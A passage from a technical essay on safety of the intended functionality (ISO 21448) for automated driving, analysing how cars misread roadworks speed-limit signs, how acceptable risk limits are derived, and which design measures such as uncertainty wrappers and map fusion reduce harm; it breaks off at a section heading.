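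Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats the car as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. The analyst looks for commands that would be unsafe in some context, even if every component works. Ahlbrecht and colleagues describe four steps, and Graubohm and colleagues add a fifth in which the analyst writes down the triggering conditions.

The analyst begins with the losses to prevent, here injury to a road worker, and the hazard that could lead to them, here a car exceeding the limit near people. The analyst then draws the control loop. The speed software is the controller, the engine and brakes are the actuators, and the camera with its sign recognition supplies the feedback. The software also stores an estimate of the current limit. Next, the analyst applies a fixed set of guidewords to one command, "set speed to recognised limit", to find unsafe versions of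 it. For each unsafe version, the analyst describes a loss scenario, which explains how the unsafe command could come about, and then identifies a road condition that could start that scenario.

| Guideword | Unsafe command | Loss scenario | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software doesn't set 60 at the start of the roadworks | The camera reports no sign, so the stored limit stays at 100 | A parked lorry hides the sign |
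| Given wrongly | The software sets 80 instead of 60 | The classifier outputs 80 and the software stores it | Dirt closes the gap in the 6 |
| Too early | The software raises the speed to 100 while workers are still alongside | The camera reads the next sign from far away and the software applies it at once | A straight road and clear air make the next sign legible early |
| Too late | The software sets 60 after the car has passed the first workers | The tracker confirms the sign only in the last few frames | Spray from a lorry |
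| Kept too long | The software keeps 100 after the car enters a town | The software changes the limit only when it reads a number | The town's name sign sets a lower limit without showing a number |
| Ended too soon | The software drops the 60 halfway through the roadworks | The software deletes a limit after a fixed distance | Long roadworks without a repeated sign |

Half of these rows involve no mistake in reading a sign. In the "too early" case, the camera works very well, and the triggering condition is good visibility. Someone who started with a list of bad weather and damaged signs would probably not think of it.

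Graubohm and colleagues, with support from Volkswagen, carried out such an analysis for the hazard of a Level 4 self-driving car coming too close to pedestrians. They considered two kinds of hazardous behaviour, failing to stop and leaving the lane, and derived 14 unsafe commands. They set aside two that concerned remote human operators. The other 12 led to 103 loss scenarios. The researchers excluded 48 of these because their causes, such as a failed control unit, belonged to ISO 26262. They linked the remaining 55 to 18 triggering conditions, including low sun that dazzles the sensors. Some conditions were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible conditions.

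The figure of 18 depends on how finely the team divided the conditions. They were testing the procedure, so they used only rainfall, a wet road, a dirty road and a dirty vehicle, whereas ISO's own list separates sleet, hail, fog and several kinds of snow. Finer categories would have made the list longer but might not have revealed anything new.

ISO's worked example of STPA is looser. As Adee reproduces it, a motorway pilot fails to brake before a collision, and the possible causes range from a blocked or wrongly mounted sensor to a message that arrives late because the car's data network is busy. Graubohm and colleagues object that the example lists these "causal factors" without separating triggering conditions from weaknesses of the car. It also leaves out the detailed loss scenarios, which they suspect could limit the analyst to causes that are already known. They also object that the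 example treats "unsafe control action" and "hazardous behaviour" as synonyms. The two can differ when a sign is misread, because the car may issue an internal command to set the speed to 80 but never reach that speed in a traffic jam.

The method's weak point is its first step, where the analyst lists hazardous behaviours. If nobody writes down that the car might speed up too early, the later steps won't add it. Graubohm and colleagues regard this as critical because the completeness of all the later steps depends on that list. Ahlbrecht and colleagues identify a similar gap in STPA, which can take account of operating conditions, such as snow over a kerb at a bus stop, but offers no systematic way to specify them. They therefore combine STPA with separate methods for specifying the intended behaviour and identifying hazardous behaviour.

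Other researchers have criticized STPA as haphazard brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues disagree because each search starts from a specific unsafe command, but they concede that nobody has a good way to check how thorough an analysis was. The table of guidewords supports both views. The guidewords led the analysts to ask what happens if a command comes too early, but the analysts had to know how town signs work to think of the town sign as an example.

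### The Volpe Center's trial

The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, tried the process on a larger scale for the country's road safety regulator. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applies the 2019 specification to an invented Level 3 motorway system. It lists four vehicle-level hazards, 59 potential triggering events involving limits of the sensors, algorithms or other parts of the system, and 22 involving foreseeable misuse.

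To stimulate ideas, they compiled 210 scenario variables from the specification, an existing taxonomy of driving conditions and the codes that US officials use to record fatal crashes. The crash codes were especially useful for identifying odd behaviour by other people. One code led to the idea that a car that follows the vehicle ahead when lane markings are missing might follow a swerving driver. An analyst studying misread signs could likewise use crash and roadworks records, which describe things that engineers may not imagine. The analyst also has to consider the opposite of each variable. For example, if a variable is that cyclists may use the road, the analyst should also consider a road where they may not.

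The trial included no simulation or driving, so its 81 triggering events are well-organised hypotheses. It did not establish how many of them would cause trouble in a real car or how many real causes the team overlooked. It also concerned lane keeping and lane changes, so it offers a procedure that could be used for signs but hardly any results about them.

### Discovery from recorded data

Recorded drives can reveal conditions that experts missed, but the few interesting scenes must first be found among thousands. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this at Bosch, described in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*. It finds scenes that the experts' current explanation fits badly and returns them to the experts.

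The explanation takes the form of a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. In a version for signs, arrows might run from "dirt" and "darkness" to "misread". Experts draw the arrows, and the data supply the probabilities by simple counting:

P(misread | dirty, dark) = (number of dirty signs misread in the dark) / (number of dirty signs in the dark)

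The network then calculates, for each record in a separate test set, the probability of what actually happened. This probability is high for a clean sign read correctly in daylight and very low for one that is misread. The method judges whether a record is surprising by its p-value, the share of training records that were at least as improbable. If 30 of 10,000 training records were at least as improbable as the misread clean sign, its p-value is at most 31/10,001, or about 0.3%. The team set the p-value threshold at 5%. A whole scene goes to the experts if more than 5% of its records are surprising.

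The experts look at each scene and either suggest a new condition or attribute the result to chance. The team adds a suggested condition to the network, relearns the probabilities and repeats the test. If fewer scenes now stand out, the condition has probably improved the explanation.

Adee and colleagues tested this on vehicles that a lidar system had failed to detect. Four lidars on the corners of a car's roof recorded traffic, mostly on European motorways, and a neural network detected vehicles around the car. The paper reports a data set of about 20,000 records, but its breakdown by road type lists 199,645 motorway points and 863 urban ones. The team used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. Two experts supplied the initial network, in which missed vehicles depended on reflections, on other objects in the way, and on whether part of the vehicle was outside the field of view.

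On average, 3.68% of the test scenes stood out. For missed vehicles, the experts examined 62 scenes and found a possible new condition in 33. They named dense traffic and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. Eight times they blamed errors in the reference labels rather than anything on the road.

| Change to the network | Change in the number of scenes that stood out | Experts' conclusion |
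|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects missed vehicles | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects how much of a vehicle is hidden | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban road affects missed vehicles | −4.2% | Inconclusive, too few urban data |
| Whether a vehicle is parked, stopped or moving affects missed vehicles | +29.0% | Rejected |

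The result for traffic density is plausible, and the method rejected ideas that had seemed reasonable to the experts. But the suggestion and the check came from the same recordings, so a fresh set would provide stronger evidence. Adee and colleagues also acknowledge that an unmodelled third factor could explain the apparent effect of traffic. With signs, a network might show roadworks as the cause of misreadings that really come from mud on temporary signs.

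The method would need some adaptation for signs. A motorway scene can contain many vehicles, while a stretch of road may have only three signs. Under the 5% rule, a single clearly surprising record is enough to flag any scene with fewer than 20 records, so an expert would have to review nearly every unexpected misreading. Grouping all the recorded passes of one sign might work better. The team would also need to know the true speed limit at each sign, which takes more work at roadworks, where the limit may change overnight.

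### How often cars misread signs

An analyst needs error rates for each condition to decide which rows of the table of conditions deserve attention. A good way to measure these rates would be to drive a car past many signs, record the true speed limit at each, and count the misread and missed signs under each condition, such as rain, darkness or dirt.

The 2026 results described earlier fall short of this. Lazar and colleagues' rate of missed signs is a single average that does not count signs read with the wrong value. The study of construction zones is closer to the roadworks example. It recorded missed signs, and a miss like those at the start of a zone would leave a car at the old, usually higher limit. Its system misread none of the 21 signs it recognised, but if those signs are a fair sample, the true misreading rate could still be as high as 13% at the usual 95% confidence. Mishra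 and colleagues found that models do much worse on video than on still images, which is a reason to distrust rates from collections of photographs.

An overall error rate also doesn't show which conditions cause the errors. Suppose one sign in 200 is badly dirty, and the car misreads 40% of those but only one in 10,000 of the rest. The overall rate is then about 0.2%, and dirty signs cause 95% of the errors. On a test drive past 1,000 signs, the car would pass about five dirty ones and misread two. If a week of rain had washed the signs first, it might make no errors on the same drive.

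These numbers are invented, but they show why a manufacturer can't apply a published average to the roadworks. It has to measure how common each condition is where its cars drive and, separately, how often the classifier misreads signs in that condition.

### Why the list stays incomplete

Becker and colleagues interviewed industry experts, who agreed that developers are unlikely ever to find every unknown hazardous scenario. Adee criticizes the standard for recommending several methods of analysis without any argument that together they are exhaustive.

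Conditions that cause misreadings can stay unknown in different ways. The developers may have "LED display" on their list without knowing how the camera responds to a particular make of display. They may never have thought of a sticker on a lorry. Or two conditions that are harmless separately may be harmful together, such as light dirt and a low sun. Adding one condition at a time, as Expósito Jiménez and colleagues did in their first round, makes it easier to identify the cause of a problem but can't reveal harmful combinations. Testing every combination isn't feasible, because the Volpe Center's 210 variables form 21,945 pairs and about 1.5 million groups of three, and far too many remain even after removing those that can't occur.

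A list can also include a category of conditions but miss cases within it. Adee cites Volvo's self-driving cars, whose developers had considered large animals but not ones that hop, so the detection system failed on kangaroos in Australia. Similarly, "dirt" on a list of sign conditions may cover mud, soot and road salt, and a classifier that copes with mud and soot could fail on road salt.

Later testing will reveal some of what the analysis missed. Adee complains that the standard has no process for feeding these findings back into the analysis, and that engineers generally treat a cause tree as something they write once. A team that discovers the lorry sticker on a test drive should add it to the tree and look for similar causes, such as the number on the back of a bus.

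The research literature gives little help in choosing between the methods. Patel and colleagues reviewed 51 papers from 2018 to 2023, selected from 1,014 search results. They list unknown scenarios among the main challenges and identify two gaps, which are little work on human factors and no unified criteria for evaluating SOTIF measures. They also note that studies often stress the effectiveness of a single approach without offering anything engineers can readily use. STPA requires expertise in modelling control structures, and Bayesian networks need a lot of data. Patel and colleagues compare the methods by their descriptions, without running them on a common problem, and mention only one study of traffic sign recognition, in which Hacker and Seewig try to detect a neural network's errors.

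The lack of common criteria makes a manufacturer's analysis hard to assess. One company might list 18 triggering conditions for misread signs and another 200, but the longer list might only split conditions such as rain into more categories. A fairer comparison would give both teams the same car and count how many of the misreadings in a later road test each team had predicted.

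## Deciding how much risk from misread signs is acceptable

No classifier reads every sign correctly, so a manufacturer has to decide how often its cars may drive at 80 past a 60 sign before the risk becomes unreasonable. Under Clause 6 of ISO 21448, developers first judge whether a hazardous behaviour could cause harm that the people involved might fail to prevent. If it could, they set an acceptance criterion, which ISO defines as a criterion "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk".

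### Severity and controllability

Both ratings use scales from ISO 26262. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable), so a higher number means less control. Controllability also depends on people other than the driver. In an example from ISO's 2019 specification, automatic emergency braking activates unnecessarily on a highway, and controllability is rated above C0 because the driver behind might not be able to brake in time. Likewise, a worker at the roadworks who sees the car coming might step back.

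ISO 26262 combines severity and controllability with a third rating, exposure, which is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. ISO 21448 leaves exposure out at this stage and considers only whether severity or controllability is zero. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise the 2022 text, a hazard needs no further treatment if it is controllable in general or results in no harm. If any hazard arising from a behaviour meets neither condition, the behaviour stays in the process and the developers need an acceptance criterion.

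Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that ISO doesn't explain why this simplified test is enough. They also find the two zeros inconsistent. A hazard is by definition a potential source of harm, so no hazard can have a severity of zero, whereas "controllable in general" allows for a few cases that nobody controls. In a large fleet, those few cases can injure people. Leaving out exposure does sensibly prevent a manufacturer from dismissing the roadworks just because its cars seldom pass any.

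### The same misread sign in four cars

The rating of the dirty 60 sign depends on what the car does after misreading it as 80. The ratings below are illustrative. They assume the collision calculated earlier, in which the car hits a worker at about 61 km/h, so severity is S3 in every case.

The last column shows how ISO 26262 would rate an electronic fault with the same effect, assuming low exposure (E2). That standard has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. The rating below A, "quality management" (QM), requires only a manufacturer's ordinary quality processes.

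| Function | Effect of the false 80 | Severity | Controllability | Acceptance criterion | Same effect from a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard display | The driver sees 80 but chooses the speed | S3 | C0 | Not required | No ASIL |
| Speed warning | No warning sounds between 60 and 80 | S3 | C1 | Required | QM |
| Automatic speed control, attentive driver | The car accelerates to 80 unless the driver intervenes | S3 | C2 | Required | ASIL A |
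| Car without a driver | The car drives at 80 | S3 | C3 | Required | ASIL B |

Only controllability changes from row to row. A driver who is shown the wrong speed limit on the dashboard still sees the cones and workers and controls the accelerator. A driver who relies on the warning may drift up to 80 because no warning sounds. With automatic speed control, the driver has to notice the error and override the car, and in a driverless car only the workers can react.

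The C0 for the display is the least certain of these ratings. If the dirt also hides the digit from the driver, the 80 on the dashboard may be the only number the driver has. A team that accounted for this would choose C1, and the display would then need an acceptance criterion, whereas a hazard rated C0 receives no further attention. Changing a rating from C2 to C3 has no effect until the developers calculate a limit.

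### Components rated "quality management"

The speed warning needs an acceptance criterion even though a fault with the same effect would rate only QM. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in another Qualcomm paper, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, that engineers often leave components rated QM out of rigorous safety analysis because of a persistent misunderstanding that such components cannot cause SOTIF hazards.

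Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a Level 2 function for hands-off motorway driving, not sign recognition. In their case, the perception software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object. In the ISO 26262 analysis, they rate the unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. They also arrive at S2 and C2 in their SOTIF analysis. Because both ratings are above zero, they have to assess the residual risk.

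The two analyses give the event the same severity and controllability ratings. Their results differ because ISO 21448 leaves out exposure at this point. With S2 and C2, the ISO 26262 table would give ASIL A at medium exposure and ASIL B at high exposure. Abbaspour and colleagues instead attribute the QM rating to the driver's responsibility for activating the function only where it is allowed. They also assume, without measuring it, that the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. Their case therefore shows that a QM component can need a SOTIF assessment, but not how dangerous this component is.

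The paper is inconsistent about the test. In some passages, a hazard needs further assessment only if severity *and* controllability are above zero. In others, including the conclusion, one *or* the other is enough. "And" is correct. Betschinske and colleagues' summary of the 2022 edition supports it, and under ISO's 2019 specification a risk was acceptable if it was either controllable in general or harmless. The hands-off case needs a criterion under both wordings, but the dashboard display needs one only under "or", because its S3 severity would be enough even if every driver could safely ignore the wrong number.

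### Four principles for setting the criterion

A criterion can be in words or numbers. One of ISO's examples compares an unwanted steering intervention with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle. A manufacturer could similarly compare the false acceleration at the roadworks with the speed a car gains going down a gentle slope. For numerical criteria, the standard names four principles and permits others.

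In the 2019 specification, the French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB, "globally at least as good") means that the residual risk of a new system is not significantly higher than that of existing systems with comparable functions and hazards. If last year's model misread one roadworks sign in 1,000, this year's should do no worse. However, "globally" allows trade-offs, so a new model could misread more roadworks signs if it made up for this by missing fewer stop signs. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives a stricter version, in which the new system must be safer than the old one. The main objection to the principle is that it needs a comparable predecessor. A driverless car has none, because the older model's accident record depends on drivers having corrected its errors.

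Positive risk balance requires an automated car to cause fewer injuries and deaths than a comparable car with a human driver. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW used this principle for its first Level 3 system, from development through to regulatory approval. In the roadworks example, speed control would be acceptable under this principle if it prevented ten accidents by drivers who overlook the limit and caused two by misreading it.

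But the ten people spared might be car occupants and the two victims road workers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against relying on a national fatality rate for this reason. A credible target needs accident rates from the conditions in which the car will operate, and the manufacturer has to check whether pedestrians and other vulnerable people face more risk than before. The target also depends on which human drivers the car is compared with, since an average that includes drunk drivers is easier to beat than one that doesn't.

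To keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a manufacturer keeps reducing it until any further reduction would demand too great a sacrifice. ISO recommended this in 2019 for new technology that has no established good practice. Adding pictures of dirty signs to the training data costs little, so a manufacturer could hardly justify leaving them out. A lidar on every car costs far more and wouldn't read the number on a sign anyway. Deciding what is reasonable is difficult because the manufacturer pays for the improvement and estimates its cost, while the workers bear the remaining risk. The manufacturer also can't derive a numerical risk limit from the principle until somebody puts a value on preventing an injury.

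The minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) principle limits the risk a new technology may add to a small fraction of the death rate of the age group least likely to die, roughly older children. Railway engineers commonly take this base rate as 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year and allow a single technical system a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵. Suppose a road worker spends 1,500 hours a year beside a lane where 1,000 cars with automatic speed control pass every hour. That makes 1.5 million passes a year, so the principle allows one death in 150 billion passes.

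That figure would be ten times less strict if only one passing car in ten had the function. Junietz, Steininger and Winner compare risks that people accept in other fields and similarly conclude that the acceptable risk varies with the group of people concerned and with the share of automated vehicles on the road. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving in Urban Environments* therefore derives separate limits for the users of automated vehicles and for several groups of other road users. The main objection to the principle is that it does not define what counts as one system. If sign recognition, steering and braking each counted separately, one car could use up the allowance three times.

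### Deriving a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour

An accident rate is hard to apply directly to a sign classifier, because most misreadings hurt nobody. An annex to the standard therefore gives an example of how to convert an acceptable rate of harm into an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour. In the notation of Putze and colleagues, slightly simplified, the relation is:

A = R × P(E) × P(C) × P(S)

A is the acceptable rate of harm and R is the rate of hazardous behaviour. As in the earlier formula for a single drive past the roadworks, P(E) is the probability that someone is in the way and P(C) is the probability that nobody then corrects the error. This formula adds P(S), the probability that the result is severe enough to count. It also includes exposure, which the Clause 6 rating leaves out.

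All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose human drivers in comparable conditions have one accident per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. The manufacturer allots a tenth of this to the hazard "car exceeds the limit because of a misread sign" and keeps the rest for everything else that can go wrong:

A = 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour

Next, suppose that someone is in the way in 5% of cases, whether a worker or another road user, and that the driver fails to correct the speed in one of five of those. Any accident counts, so P(S) is 1. The product is 0.01, or one accident per hundred hazardous behaviours. Dividing by it gives the limit:

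R = 10⁻⁷ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ hazardous behaviours per hour

The acceptable limit is therefore one instance of speeding due to a misread sign per 100,000 hours of driving. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive one hour a day, this would happen about once a day and cause an accident about every 100 days. If a car passes a sign that would be hazardous to misread once every ten hours, it can misread at most one in 10,000 of these signs. A classifier that misreads one in 1,000 would be at ten times the limit. Showing by test that a car stays below the limit is a separate task.

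Putze and colleagues object that the probabilities in the annex's formula lack some of the conditions they depend on. For example, the severity of a collision depends on the hazardous behaviour, since a car that enters the roadworks at 100 does more damage than one at 80. They also object that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several may lead to the same harm. If missed signs and wrongly applied signs each had their own limit of 10⁻⁵, they and misread signs could together cause 3 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, three times the allotted share.

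To correct this, Putze and colleagues add up the risk over every known combination of triggering condition (T), hazardous behaviour (B) and hazardous event (E) that can lead to the harm (H):

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

Dirt that leads to a misreading would be one term in the sum, and a parked lorry that leads to a missed sign would be another. The sum is an upper bound because it counts an accident twice if two combinations contribute to it, but it covers only the combinations that the developers have found. It also requires a frequency for each triggering condition. Dirt has a frequency, at least in principle, but for a sign repainted to deceive cars, developers rate the feasibility of the attack instead under ISO/SAE 21434.

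Their third objection is that the annex treats the probabilities as known from field data, although these probabilities depend on the system. A car that drives mostly on motorways encounters different roadworks from one that stays in town, and a driver who trusts the speed control may correct it less often than the drivers in the data did.

An acceptable average risk across a fleet can still include an unacceptable risk to particular people. If one badly soiled sign makes every passing car speed up for a week, the workers at that site are in danger all week, even though the fleet as a whole may stay within its limit. The 2022 edition therefore adds the condition, quoted by Putze and colleagues, that there must be no known scenario "that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) similarly separates "global" acceptance criteria from "scenario-based"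 ones, and its safety argument has to satisfy both.

### Who chooses the figures

ISO 21448 does not prescribe the accident rate, the tenth or the resulting limit. The manufacturer chooses them, taking account of any relevant law, and has to justify the choice. Putze and colleagues found no requirement in Clauses 6, 7 or 9 to quantify risk, so the manufacturer need not use numbers. Abbaspour and colleagues give 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre as an example target for their hands-off function. At 60 km/h that is 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, six times the limit derived here.

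Such choices are partly moral, because ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Regulators have made part of that judgment for automated driving. Nolte and colleagues report that UN Regulation No. 157, for Level 3 systems, and the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, for Level 4, both define risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Manufacturers must show before approval that their systems are free from such risk.

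This rules out a baseline that includes drunk or careless drivers, but does not give an accident rate for competent and careful ones. Accident statistics cover all drivers, so somebody has to estimate how much lower the rate would be without the careless ones. If it would be half as high, the invented limit falls to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Putze and colleagues note that the UN regulation also requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. The authority that reviews the manufacturer's figures should therefore at least know where they come from.

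### Counting on the driver to correct the car

With automatic speed control at Level 1 or 2, the limit depends heavily on P(C), the probability that the driver fails to correct the error. A manufacturer has some reason to rely on the driver, who is responsible for watching the road and can brake at any time. The car also gains speed over several seconds, which gives the driver more time to react than a sudden swerve would.

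But a driver who is responsible for catching an error may still miss it. ISO's 2019 specification already allowed analysts to assume that the driver would react late or not at all, and ISO notes in the 2022 edition that overconfidence in the system can lead to misuse. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that hands-off driving weakens the usual reliance on the driver, partly because drivers may not know in which conditions they can safely activate the function. At the roadworks, a driver may not know that dirt can make the car read a 60 sign as an 80. Better sign recognition could make this worse, since a driver who has seen the car read thousands of signs correctly has little reason to check the next one.

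If drivers fail to correct the speed half the time instead of one time in five, the limit falls from 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. In a car without a driver, P(C) is 1 unless the people outside can get out of the way, and the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A manufacturer that doubts its estimate of drivers' attention can use this stricter limit for its driver-assistance systems too, but the classifier then has to be five times as reliable.

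## Design changes that keep a misread sign from causing harm

If a car misreads too many signs to meet its acceptance criterion, Clause 8 of ISO 21448 calls for changes to the design. Developers can improve the system, restrict what it does, hand authority back to the driver, or counter foreseeable misuse. ISO's 2019 specification groups the measures this way, and the 2022 edition keeps the same four groups. Developers also have to estimate how each measure affects the intended function. This is a large part of the work with signs, because most measures that remove one error introduce another.

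### Improving the reading

The most direct remedy for the dirty 60 is to train the classifier on dirty signs. Where photographs of them are scarce, developers can add the dirt by computer. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues added nine kinds of degradation to photographs of German signs, including dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens and darkness. A classifier retrained on dirty signs should confuse fewer dirty digits, but it may make new mistakes. If it has learned that a closed loop can be a dirty 6, it may read a slightly dirty 80 as 60. ISO therefore asks developers to retest the functions that depend on a change. On every release, they also repeat the tests of triggering events that earlier led to potentially hazardous behaviour.

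A sharper camera lets the car read a clean sign from further away, but dirt can still obscure a sign, and the larger images take more computing power.

The software can also require more evidence before it accepts a limit. The system in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* must track a sign for at least 15 frames, and at least 80% of the readings must agree. This filters out brief errors, but it delays the response to every sign and misses signs that are visible only briefly. At ten frames a second, the tracking takes at least 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 33 m. The dirty 60 still passes the filter because the error is the same from frame to frame.

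Several classifiers can vote on the same image. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, trained three neural networks on the same German sign pictures and tested them on about 6,300 other pictures. They counted severe errors, such as reading a 30 as an 80. The best single network made 17, and so did a majority vote of all three. A weighted vote, which added up the networks' probabilities and gave more weight to networks that had made fewer dangerous errors in an earlier test, made 11.

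The majority vote was at a disadvantage because the researchers used the weakest network's answer when all three disagreed. A car could instead report that the sign is unreadable. The gap between 17 and 11 is also small enough that chance may explain some of it. The severity scale rates reading a 120 sign as 60 and reading a 60 sign as 120 as equally bad, so a manufacturer mainly concerned about speeding would need different weights.

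### Estimating uncertainty on the road

A car could act more cautiously on doubtful readings if it could detect them, but the classifier's own confidence is an unreliable way to do so. Mishra and colleagues show a decorative blue roadside board that matched none of their system's 41 sign types. The system classified it as a direction sign with 89% confidence, well above the 60% at which the software locks a label.

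In 2019, Kläs and Sembach of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE proposed the uncertainty wrapper, a separate component that leaves the classifier unchanged and estimates the probability that its answer is wrong under the current conditions. The estimate accounts for the classifier's own limits, the quality of the input, and use outside the intended scope, such as using a system built for German signs in another country. In an example from Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, the wrapper uses the camera image, a rain sensor and GPS, and the same reading of "speed limit 50" has an error bound of 0.2%, 1.7% or 100%, depending on the situation.

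To build a wrapper, developers choose factors that affect image quality, such as rain or darkness. An algorithm then builds a decision tree that uses these factors to sort training images into groups with similar error rates. The developers sort a separate set of calibration images with the same tree and count the errors in each group. From each count, they calculate an upper bound on the group's error rate. Groß and colleagues used a confidence level of 99.9% for this bound. On the road, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and outputs that group's bound.

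A low bound takes a lot of data. If a group contains *n* independent images and the classifier reads them all correctly, a standard bound *u* on the error rate follows from

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.001

With 200 images, the smallest group that Groß and colleagues allowed, *u* is 3.4%. With 1,000 images it is 0.7%.

Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper to sequences of images. A majority vote over the frames so far determines the label, and the decision tree also uses the number of frames that agree with it and the certainty of those readings. In tests on sequences of ten images, the classifier misread 7.89% of single images. Voting reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image. The wrapper gave its lowest error bound, 0.72%, for 65.9% of readings. The original wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many readings.

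Groß and colleagues also tried multiplying the error probabilities of the frames, as if the frames were independent. This produced badly overconfident estimates, while the new wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence.

These results are less reassuring for the dirty 60 sign. A bound of 0.72% is 72 times the illustrative limit of one misreading in 10,000 signs derived earlier, although it also counts harmless confusions. The wrapper is therefore more useful for deciding when to be cautious than for proving that a reading is safe. The researchers added the dirt themselves and could record how much there was, but a car has to estimate it from the image. If the car fails to detect the dirt, ten steady readings of 80 will raise the wrapper's confidence in the wrong answer. The calibration images also came from only 392 recorded approaches to signs, each repeated with 28 sets of simulated conditions,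 so they are weaker evidence than the same number of images of separate signs.

Another method, conformal prediction, outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For the dirty sign, the set might be "60 or 80", and the car could then choose 60. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found that wrappers gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, while combining the two methods produced the sets that adapted best to each case.

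*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) tests a different monitor, SafeML, on sign recognition in a simulated convoy. SafeML compares the colours in an image with those in the training images of the predicted class and flags large differences. When it flags a reading, the vehicle falls back to a basic form of adaptive cruise control. SafeML flagged an 80 sign that the classifier had read as 120, but it also flagged some correct readings, and the paper also reports occasional misses. Comparing colours works better for dark or washed-out images than for a 6 with a few dirty pixels. The fallback may not help at roadworks if the cruise control holds the previous 100 km/h.

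Other recent work deals with how a vehicle should use such estimates, though not specifically for signs. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a vehicle that slows down when its perception network is uncertain. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025), which deals with automated parking, combines an object detector's uncertainty with environmental conditions identified in a hazard analysis. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) proposes a "shield" that blocks an action if measured rates of perception error suggest that it could be too dangerous. At the roadworks, a shield could block acceleration to 80 while 60 remained plausible. Its guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, and a new kind of dirt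 could push them outside. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* project is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international technical specification on describing and measuring uncertainty in AI systems.

### A map as a second source

The software can compare the camera's reading with the speed limit stored in a map for the car's position. If the two disagree, the result depends on which source the software follows. ISO includes maps in the evaluation of functional insufficiencies, so developers have to analyse an outdated map as well as a weak classifier.

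| Situation | Camera prevails | Map prevails | Lower limit prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| True limit 60; camera reads 80, map says 60 | 80, too fast | 60, correct | 60, correct |
| True limit 60; camera reads 60, map says 100 | 60, correct | 100, too fast | 60, correct |
| True limit 60; camera reads 80, map says 100 | 80, too fast | 100, too fast | 80, too fast |
| Roadworks gone, true limit 100; camera reads 100, map still says 60 | 100, correct | 60, too slow | 60, too slow |

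Choosing the lower of the camera and map limits prevents the most speeding, but it makes the car slow down needlessly where the map still shows old roadworks. A false 30 from the camera would also make the car brake on a motorway, even if the map correctly showed 120.

The rule also determines whether the map adds a second safeguard. If the map always prevails, an outdated entry is enough to make the car speed, so the map only replaces one single-point functional insufficiency with another. If the lower limit prevails, the car speeds only when both sources give too high a limit. The classifier's weakness is then a multiple-point insufficiency for speeding, but it remains a single-point one for needless braking, because either source can cause that alone.

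A manufacturer can claim credit for the second source only if the two sources do not fail under the same condition. An analyst can check this by asking whether any triggering condition found under Clause 7 defeats both. Glare and foliage affect the camera but not the map. New roadworks can defeat both sources because the signs may be muddy and the map out of date. An attacker could also defeat both deliberately.

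Other second sources share different weaknesses with the camera. A second camera behind the same windscreen is exposed to the same ice and low sun. A second classifier trained on the same pictures has the same gaps, which may be one reason the majority vote of Gao and colleagues did no better than their best network. Even a map can repeat the camera's error if the manufacturer updates it with readings from its own cars, since every passing car may report the dirty 60 sign as 80.

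### Restricting the function

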